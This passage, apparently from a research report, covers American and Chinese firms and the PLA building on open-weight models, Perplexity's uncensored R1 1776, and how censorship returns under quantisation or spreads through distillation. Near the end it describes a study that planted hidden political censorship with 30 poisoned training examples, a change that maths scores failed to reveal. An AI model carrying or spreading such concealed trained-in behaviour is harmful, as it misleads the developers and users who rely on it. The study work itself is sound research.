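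Cursor may not have broken the licence by launching Composer 2 without the name, because Moonshot can waive its own condition and may have done so in the agreement it described as authorised. The agreement's terms aren't public, and Digital Applied still called the question unresolved in May. Moonshot's later statements suggest it was satisfied, perhaps because the dispute had given it more publicity than a label in Cursor's menu would have.

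### From Kimi to SpaceX's computers

Cursor was already planning to stop using Kimi. In June 2026, Truell reportedly told a company conference about a new model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters. Cursor and SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, were training it from scratch on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to 虎嗅网's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026). SpaceX had just exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion of its own shares.

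In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the companies wanted their first joint model to compete with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, which Cursor (2026) presented as an early example of what the two could build together. Cursor had therefore arranged an alternative to its Chinese base model within months of launching Composer 2, but doing so required one of the world's largest collections of GPUs.

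### Cognition and AI Singapore

Cognition, the American company that makes the coding agent Devin, had taken a similar route in October 2025 with SWE-1.5, a fast coding model for its Windsurf editor. Cognition said it had started from an open-source model but did not name it. Developers widely identified the base as one of Zhipu's GLM models. As with Cursor, Cognition's main contribution was reinforcement learning on software tasks with its own tools.

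AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, builds its SEA-LION models to handle Southeast Asian languages better than American or Chinese models do. It trained the first version from scratch and based later ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, though the same generation also includes one based on Gemma.

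This approach makes sense for a small country because pretraining is expensive and mostly teaches a model things that don't depend on the region, such as programming and English. AI Singapore can spend its money on collecting texts in Thai, Malay or Tamil and testing whether models understand them. It can reuse those texts and tests with another base model.

### American releases above 100 billion parameters

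Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as covered by 华尔街见闻, found that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of the year were fine-tunes, quantised copies, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion.

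This finding isn't evidence that most large American AI products are built on Chinese models. Two chip companies, AMD and Nvidia, published more new models than anyone else, over 200 each, but many of these are existing models optimised for the companies' own chips. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original one of that size. A copy of a DeepSeek model that runs well on AMD hardware helps AMD sell hardware, but it isn't a new AI product, and AMD's business doesn't depend on DeepSeek in particular.

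The finding also misses products such as Composer 2, because their makers don't publish the weights. It therefore understates American reliance on Chinese models in this respect, though it overstates it in another. Asking companies which models they run would give better evidence. Sequoia Capital says in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that it believes most American AI start-ups use Chinese open weights somewhere in their systems, but this is an investor's impression and not a survey result.

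### Western open-weight releases

Cursor had few strong American options when it chose a base model. According to Tunguz, the leading American open models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for the Chinese ones. The obvious American candidate, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was released in August 2025 and scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's general index of model ability, while Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. That 7.4-point difference is almost as large as the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026, though both scores have wide margins of error.

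Western companies have since released much larger models. Nvidia published Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and in July 2026 Thinking Machines followed with Inkling, which Hugging Face lists at 952 billion. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December.

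These companies have different reasons for giving models away. Nvidia sells chips, and good open models give people a reason to buy them. In August it released the much smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with software that sends each task to a suitable model, because it wants companies to run several. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Hugging Face noted in spring that Tinker offered only open-weight models, so before Inkling, Thinking Machines depended on other developers for its main product. Amazon pitched Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's December 2026 article *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

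People are using the new models, though not yet on Qwen's scale. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November, according to 凤凰网. A smaller Thinking Machines model, Inkling-2-Mini, received 6,921 likes in 13 days, the fastest start for any Western model on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand counted 30.7 million downloads of Nvidia's models between August 2025 and March 2026, about 3% of Qwen's cumulative total.

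### The Relative Adoption Metric

Because small models collect far more downloads than large ones, Lambert and Brand introduced the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m has had t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among the leading models in m's size class, b. A score of 1 means that a model has matched the tenth-highest count, which Lambert and Brand treat as the target for its class. They chose the tenth because one or two hugely popular models would distort an average.

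For example, gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million downloads after 60 days, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million. But gpt-oss-120b had a RAM score of 13.7 and Qwen3.5-4B had 4.1, because that many downloads is much more unusual for a large model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were exceptional by this measure. gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after one week and 19 after two, then fell to 11 by day 60. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 for its first 90 days, although DeepSeek is much better known for open models than Nvidia is. Lambert and Brand take these results as a sign that American models are relatively popular, even long after their release.

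The comparison is less favourable to the American models than it looks, because both are in the class between 100 and 250 billion parameters, where they had little competition. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had about six times as many downloads as the next model in the class, an old one from Mistral. Their smaller size probably helped too, since a model with 120 billion parameters fits on one 80 GB GPU at 4 bits, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, needs several. Zhipu's GLM-5, a Chinese model in the largest class, did just as well, scoring 20 after 30 days.

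DeepSeek V3.2's low score didn't last either. The model had 648,000 downloads after 90 days but 16 million by 23 May, less than six months after its release. The 180-day target for its class was about 1.1 million, so its RAM score would be around 15. Lambert and Brand's figures don't explain the jump. The jump may reflect real demand or a few automated systems, but it makes V3.2 a poor example of a model people ignored.

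RAM is still useful for spotting a successful launch early. It shows that developers will adopt an American open model if it is good and a convenient size, but it doesn't measure whether they build on the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Any company that builds on open weights starts with a model somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. Hugging Face's autumn report, published on 30 November 2026, found that leading open models took two to five months to match closed models' scores on a combined ranking, according to 凤凰网. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, and a capability gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

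*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. It matches each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on one index. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored the same as a version of Claude released 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These delays change constantly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and the delay grew by a day each day after that. Part of the range in Hugging Face's estimate may come from measuring at different times between releases. Over a longer period, Raschka found no steady trend towards parity. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. Closed developers may also have had better models that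 they hadn't released, in which case the real delay was longer.

The gap is smallest in the kind of work Composer does. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that gives every model the same tools, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the leading model 74%. The average task cost $3.99 with GLM-5.3 and $13.41 with Fable 5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers these open models capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

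Open models do worse in some other areas. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, close to the four to seven months that the UK's AI safety institute found earlier in the year, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mozilla also reports a wide gap in professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

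### Who captures the value

The argument for building on Chinese models is that the downstream company keeps most of the value and avoids the cost of pretraining. Tunguz sees Composer 2 as proof that open models let start-ups compete with much larger companies. Cursor had the customers, the editor and detailed knowledge of how programmers work, while Moonshot supplied a general model that many rivals could also download.

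The price SpaceX paid supports this view, although SpaceX was buying the whole company and not just Composer. Moonshot presumably received some payment through its partnership, but nothing suggests that it was comparable. Fireworks also benefited. By August 2026 it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. American companies can evidently make money from open models they did not train.

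The savings on pretraining are harder to judge. By Robinson's figure, Kimi accounted for a quarter of the computing, so a company that wants a product as good as Composer 2 may still have to pay for the other three-quarters. But starting from Kimi also saved Cursor time and reduced the risk of failure. Training a trillion-parameter model from scratch requires specialists, a huge amount of text and usually some expensive mistakes. Cursor launched Composer 2 within eight weeks of Kimi K2.5's release.

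Few companies could do what Cursor did. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of the 1,411 respondents to a question about challenges, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs and 18% named the difficulty of fine-tuning. A company without Cursor's engineers may well spend less overall by renting a closed model.

### How dependent the buyer becomes

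The opposing argument is that a company built on Chinese weights depends on its supplier's next release, licence terms and technical choices. Sequoia Capital extends this argument to American developers that train their own models, because some of them use Chinese models as teachers. Its example is Inkling, which Thinking Machines pretrained independently but also trained with synthetic data.

Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored about 3 points higher than K2.5 on Epoch AI's index. Four weeks later, Cursor still based Composer 2.5 on K2.5. Switching would have meant repeating the continued pretraining Cursor had done on K2.5, so its investment tied it more to one set of weights than to Moonshot. A company in this position can keep improving its product for some time even if its supplier stops publishing models.

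It would fall behind eventually, and the next open release may come late or not at all. Kimi K4 may be delayed, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed. Customers who only rent a Chinese model can also face price rises. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. But anyone with the weights can run the model elsewhere, which limits how much the developer can charge.

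Most large Chinese models have permissive licences, so licence risk is not particular to Chinese models. 华尔街见闻 reports that only 29% of American models above 20 billion parameters had an Apache or MIT licence, while 41% had custom terms and 30% did not clearly state a licence. A lawyer might reasonably prefer DeepSeek's MIT licence to the licensing of many of these American models.

The point about technical choices is stronger. Cursor worked with another company, Colfax, on code that speeds up training for an arrangement of a model's layers that programmers call "DeepSeek shapes", after the company that popularised it. The code is now part of a public software library, so Chinese developers can use it too. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models helps to improve them, which leads to further adoption.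 Cursor's code is a small example of this loop.

However, Moonshot got less back from Composer 2 than the loop implies, because Cursor published only its methods and kept the improved weights and its users' data. AI Singapore fits the loop better, since it released its Qwen-based model for anyone to study, including Alibaba. But AI Singapore has also shown that a national programme can change suppliers and keep its own data and tests.

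By December 2026, an American company that wanted to avoid Chinese weights had better options than Cursor did in March. By Raschka's figures, choosing Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro meant using a base model about three months behind. That gap is a modest drawback for a bank or a government contractor with strict rules about suppliers, but it could be too large for a coding start-up whose customers can switch to a better tool in an afternoon.

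## ChatBIT: a Chinese military model built on Llama

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a version of Meta's Llama that they had fine-tuned to answer questions on military subjects. They built it without Meta's agreement, whereas Cursor had its supplier's agreement when it built Composer 2 on Chinese weights nearly two years later. Two of the six worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

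The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought the ChatBIT paper to wide attention on 1 November. There is little evidence that the model worked well. Within months, Chinese military buyers were asking for Chinese models by name.

### How the researchers made and tested ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wanted a model for open-source intelligence, the gathering and interpretation of public material such as news reports. They complained that existing language models invented too many facts for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them to create ChatBIT. Three of the researchers were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably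 gave the model its name, and one was at Minzu University.

Reuters identified the base as Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Meta released the original LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. The paper's abstract gives the base as "LLaMA-13B", so ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the original. By the time Reuters published its story, Meta had released Llama 3.2, and ChatBIT's base was badly outdated.

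The researchers tested ChatBIT on military questions against one other model, Vicuna-13B, which other developers had fine-tuned from the same Llama model for general conversation. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of another, ROUGE. Both measures count the words or short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a false answer can score higher than a correct one. If the reference is "The base has two runways", the false answer "The base has three runways" contains four of its five words, while the correct answer "A pair of runways serves the base" contains only three.

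A model can therefore raise its score by imitating the style of the reference answers, and fine-tuning on 100,000 dialogues teaches style well. The gains may also reflect better knowledge, but these measures can't separate the two. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The 90% figure was a claim about Vicuna's general ability, and ChatBIT's lead of a few points in word overlap doesn't show how it would compare with GPT-4.

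Cheung (2024), an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, was more impressed. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung called ChatBIT apparently powerful and described two examples from the ChatBIT paper. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. ChatBIT also gave a more detailed explanation of a Chinese term for evaluating weapons. But the researchers picked both examples, and anyone could have answered the first question with a search engine.

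Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. This comparison understates the effect of fine-tuning, since training on 1,000 examples greatly improved the s1 model's mathematics. If each ChatBIT record had 500 tokens, one training pass over all 50 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single data-centre GPU could do in a day. Such training can teach a model the vocabulary and format of military answers, but not secrets, because the records came from the public internet.

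Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service. The researchers wrote that they would explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

### Meta's ban and its exception for the United States

Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy.

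Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, also considers them hard to enforce once a model is public. Outsiders learned of ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper. Even then, Meta would have needed a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese military institute to enforce its licence. Licences are more effective against a company such as Cursor, which has customers, investors and a reputation to protect.

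On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta made Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors. Fortune (2024) noted that Llama's licence prohibited military use, so the announcement amounted to an exception for the US and its contractors. Until then, the ban had mainly restricted those willing to comply with it, including American contractors.

One early result was Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that the American company Scale AI fine-tuned for national security work and offered inside controlled government systems. Its launch shows that a product was available, but is no better evidence of military value than ChatBIT's paper.

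### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

Chinese military researchers had alternatives to Llama even before DeepSeek-R1. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found several in patent applications from 2024. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology referred repeatedly to two Llama models in a proposal for processing satellite data. But a research academy owned by the state arms maker Norinco chose ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, as the base for its intelligence model. In December 2024, Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, and colleagues applied for a patent on a system that turns English websites into Chinese news briefs. Their application mentions Llama and three Chinese models, including ChatGLM and Qwen.

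DeepSeek then spread quickly. The earliest procurement document Haver found that names DeepSeek is from February 2025, the month after R1's release. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in documents from the PLA and the defence industry, significantly more than to ChatGLM or Qwen. Some documents mention DeepSeek several times, so there were fewer purchases under discussion than references.

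The three examples from 2025 in the following table come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, in which McFaul and Bresnick reviewed thousands of the PLA's AI-related notices for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The others come from a joint report by two US congressional committees, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

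| Date | What the PLA buyer requested | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to run and adapt on a military office network | GLM |
| March 2025 | A training range for cyber operations | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 GPUs for research on radar and infrared signatures | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
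| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

The sixteen H100s in the May 2025 request have 1,280 GB of memory, about nine times what a 70-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits. Full fine-tuning would take about 840 GB, so the laboratory may have planned to retrain the model and not just run it. "DeepSeek-70B" is very probably the largest of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, and that model is built on Llama. If so, a PLA laboratory was still building on Meta's weights, through a model with a Chinese name.

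PLA writers who prefer DeepSeek value its ability to run on Huawei's chips and see it as a way to depend less on Western suppliers, according to Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025). Chinese researchers had also complained that Llama was trained on too little Chinese text and had too little military knowledge.

### What each kind of document proves

Research papers and patent applications are proof of interest and sometimes of an experiment. In one of the more concrete papers that Cheung describes, researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. The reward score rose by about 25–31%, but only in a simulation the researchers had designed.

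Some of the papers contain technical mistakes. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA artillery academy who consider R1 too big for small unmanned vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3. But both models are built on V3-Base and are the same size. At 4 bits per parameter, either would take about 336 GB, far more than a small drone's computer could hold. Another paper claims that DeepSeek is small enough to run on drones, which could only be true of the distilled versions.

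A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered it. For example, Reuters could not confirm whether anyone fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that scout in packs, according to DroneXL (2025). One project can also produce more than one notice. The March 2025 notice for a cyber training range lists "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements, and the congressional committees quote the same phrases from a notice dated 10 July. These may be two stages of one project, which a simple count of notices would treat as two projects.

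Partly for such reasons, estimates of DeepSeek's presence in PLA procurement vary widely. Cheung and Lau found dozens of distinct documents over six months in 2025, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Taiwan News reported that Reuters found about a dozen tenders that year, and the Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all those Jamestown had seen. All these counts would miss secret purchases, so the PLA may use DeepSeek much more than the notices suggest. Alternatively, it may have bought little of what it asked for.

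Contract awards are stronger evidence, because they show that a buyer chose a supplier. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a computer company in Shanxi province. But an award doesn't prove that the product works, and a supplier may have exaggerated to win it. In February 2026, the PLA barred 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents.

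Suppliers' own announcements should also be read with caution. TRS, a Chinese data company, suggested in its annual report that customers for its DeepSeek-based intelligence model included two PLA universities and "multiple defense departments". This is among the most direct public claims of military use, but TRS had an obvious reason to advertise it. According to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), Norinco presented a military vehicle, the P60, as powered by DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 km/h. Norinco unveiled the vehicle in February 2025, only weeks after R1's release, which left little time for serious integration and testing. DeepSeek may therefore have had a minor role, such as interpreting spoken orders.

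Proof of use in service would have to come from the users, captured equipment or intelligence agencies, and little of it is public. A senior engineer at an AVIC design institute, who had helped develop two of the PLA's fighter jets, said his team used DeepSeek in its research. Chinese police forces were also using it, mostly to draft documents. The congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

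McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. Yet they also write in the same article that the PLA "is deploying" Chinese models for military purposes. That is plausible, but most of their evidence consists of requests.

These documents also do not establish that the model's developer helped. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to The Jerusalem Post. This may be true, but a unit can download DeepSeek's weights without asking the company, just as the ChatBIT team used Llama without Meta's help. Showing cooperation therefore requires evidence beyond use of the model. For instance, the congressional committees reported several visits to Zhipu's offices by people associated with a PLA cyber unit, but had only moderate confidence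 that the visits indicated a working relationship.

### Why armed forces run models on their own networks

Armed forces have the same reason as hospitals and banks to keep their data away from a commercial API, and their rules are stricter. With open weights, a unit can fine-tune a model on secret material inside an isolated network. The supplier also cannot withdraw the model during a war or change it after the unit has finished testing.

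PLA researchers have also used distillation to meet the same needs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report, covers a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, a PLA intelligence and cyber unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. The unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work entirely within military networks.

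Local deployment is even more important for equipment in the field, where an enemy may jam communications. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support targeting decisions after losing contact. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. These are specialised vision models, much smaller than R1. A general language model, even a freely available one, may be the wrong starting point for many battlefield tasks.

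A unit that runs a model locally must buy the hardware, keep the software working and install improvements itself, often without the developer's help. Some PLA analysts worry that open-source components could expose code or let an adversary manipulate the system. An isolated network reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't remove flaws already hidden in the downloaded files.

### New capability or saved time and money?

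Meta had trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, about 20,000 times the estimated 50 million used to fine-tune ChatBIT. A team of six could not realistically have repeated that work, but they did not need Llama in particular. The researchers could have started with ChatGLM, or with BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. If Meta had never published LLaMA, they would probably have built a somewhat worse model or published their paper later.

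Closed weights would not have stopped them either. PLA researchers distilled GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had never published, and others with links to the arms industry used Anthropic's closed Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data.

Chinese open models are a different case, because the PLA might have obtained them even if they had not been published. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the PLA draws on civilian companies for AI. If DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private, the Chinese state could probably have arranged a copy for important military users. Publication let more people try the model, and sooner. A regional unit or a small contractor could test R1 from the day of its release, without a large budget or DeepSeek's approval.

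A downloaded model does not include the military data and specialist review that a military system also needs, and these take longer to obtain. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science, whose work Haver reviews, listed a shortage of suitable training texts and the difficulty of training on state secrets among the main obstacles. In the Norinco academy's patent, the designers planned to collect data from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images, technical measurements and public sources, then turn it into nine datasets. Military specialists would check and regularly update the examples for fine-tuning.

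Testing may be harder still. Chinese evaluators cited by Cheung and Lau found that DeepSeek's response times fluctuated, that its results were hard to reproduce on a strained network and that many tests used too few cases. The version they examined for small platforms sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. A commander could work with a clumsy translation but would be better off without a system that picks the wrong target. Better weights may reduce such errors, but the PLA would still have to test for them under realistic conditions.

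The public evidence points more to savings of time and money than to a new military capability. Most of the documented requests are for translation, summaries, software development and other work that staff already do. Doing this work faster could still matter a great deal in an organisation as large as the PLA, particularly in intelligence, where analysts have far more material than they can read.

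Cyber operations are the most likely exception. A model that writes working attack code doesn't need to be connected to a radar or a missile, and its users can test the code on a training range within minutes. Published weights could therefore become a military cyber capability with much less additional work. The notices for cyber ranges show that the PLA is interested, but McFaul and Bresnick say that public documents give only a limited view of its offensive cyber abilities.

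## R1 1776: what a derivative keeps from its base model

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. The name refers to the year of American independence. The retraining worked, but a compressed copy of one version again refused to answer such questions. Derivatives can also keep traits that are harder to notice, because they appear only in one language or affect only certain kinds of training.

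### How Perplexity retrained R1

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's official app has filters on its servers that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects. These filters are separate from R1's weights, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them, but it still has the evasive habits R1 learned in training.

To remove these habits, experts listed about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity then built a classifier to spot text about them in several languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the company selected 40,000 prompts this way, discarded any with personal information and fine-tuned R1 on factual answers with the reasoning written out. Perplexity didn't disclose where the new answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

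Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. The company's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as fully "uncensored" and on par with R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

In a larger check, reported in *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models treated as harmless. R1 1776 censored none of them. Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were outright refusals and the rest were stock statements favourable to China, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship.

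Naseh and colleagues also tested the original R1 on translated prompts, and it censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They tested R1 1776 only in English, so the evidence on the full-size model in other languages comes mainly from Perplexity itself.

An uncensored answer can still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer most of the prompts too, then asked GPT-4.1 to pick the more accurate of the two models' answers, and it chose R1's 58% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. GPT-4.1 can also make mistakes, but the result suggests that R1 already had much of the knowledge and that Perplexity mainly removed its tendency to withhold it.

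### How compression brought the censorship back

Perplexity also published a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, built on the model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Llama. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this version without a fixed list of questions. Their program got the model to name sensitive subjects, used each one to find more, and then made six requests about every subject. A subject counted as forbidden if the model refused at least half of the requests.

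R1 1776 discussed all the China-related topics at 16 bits per parameter, but at 8 bits it refused to discuss ten groups of them, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been running a quantised version, which was much more censored than the one Perplexity had evaluated. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues, who used the same API, found no censorship. They may have run their tests after the fix, or the full-size model may have been less affected.

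The loss is surprising because 8-bit quantisation usually has almost no effect on a model's test scores. A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers the plausible explanation that fine-tuning may have changed the weights by less than the distance between two rounding levels. Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.30 and 0.30. Eight bits give 256 levels, about 0.0024 apart. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.1370 to 0.1375, both values round to 0.1376 and the change disappears. Other weights will round to the next level and change by more than they did in fine-tuning, so rounding distorts the retraining more than it cleanly reverses it.

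The post also suggests that quantisation may have returned the model to its original state, because DeepSeek trained R1 at 8 bits. This might apply to the full-size model, but it can't explain the result for the smaller one, whose weights came from Llama.

R1 1776's page on the Hub lists 12 quantised copies. The full-size model takes up about 1.34 TB at 16 bits, so most people who run it on their own hardware will probably choose one of these. Perplexity's tests don't show how any of them behaves.

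### Political stance without refusals

Even a model that never refuses can keep a political position. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, examined two "uncensored" derivatives whose makers had edited the weights to remove refusals. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, gave each model and its original 22 pairs of opposing statements. Most concerned Taiwan, and each pair set Taiwan's official position against China's. For each pair, the score was

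d = P(yes | Taiwan's position) − P(yes | China's position)

where P is the probability that the model answers yes. An average of +1 means full agreement with Taiwan's position, and −1 full agreement with China's.

The edit stopped Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from ever refusing to discuss the 1989 crackdown and raised its average by between 0.21 and 0.34, depending on the script or language. The edited model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether Ko asked in English, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan or in the simplified characters used in China. A four-sentence system prompt had far more effect, raising the model's score to between 0.93 and 0.97.

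The other model was Bolt, from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's original gave a 6% probability of "yes" to the same claim about Taiwan in traditional characters, and 91% to identical wording in simplified characters. The gap could come from text generated by Chinese models, which Nvidia used in Bolt's later training, or from ordinary web pages. Ko searched 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that those in simplified characters used Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. All four models were compressed to 2 bits, so the results might differ at full precision.

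### When the censorship enters a model

Most of DeepSeek's censorship seems to come from the later stages of training. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports tests by the non-profit SpeechMap, which put 50 questions about China to several DeepSeek models. When asked in Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, R1 to 30%, and the May 2025 update of R1 to 2%, or one question. The update remained fairly open in English. DeepSeek built all three models on V3-Base, so the training of V3-Base can't account for the difference. A company that replaces one version of R1 with the next may therefore end up building on a more censored model without expecting it.

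Qwen2.5 shows a similar pattern. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the model's base version to imitate the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. The two versions then matched on other subjects too, but still differed greatly on sensitive Chinese topics. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. Someone who starts from a base version can therefore avoid some of what the developer added later, but not attitudes the model picked up from web text.

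Distillation passed on little of R1's censorship in Naseh and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek's six distilled models censored 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. However, Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model refused every group of China-related topics they identified. The two teams used different prompts and methods, and neither study shows which result better represents ordinary use.

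Naseh and colleagues also showed that distillation can easily transmit censorship. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to the 1,000 reasoning examples from the s1 project. A small Qwen model trained on this mixture censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor some other Chinese topics. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the censorship.

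### US government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. Its first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared R1, R1's May update and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

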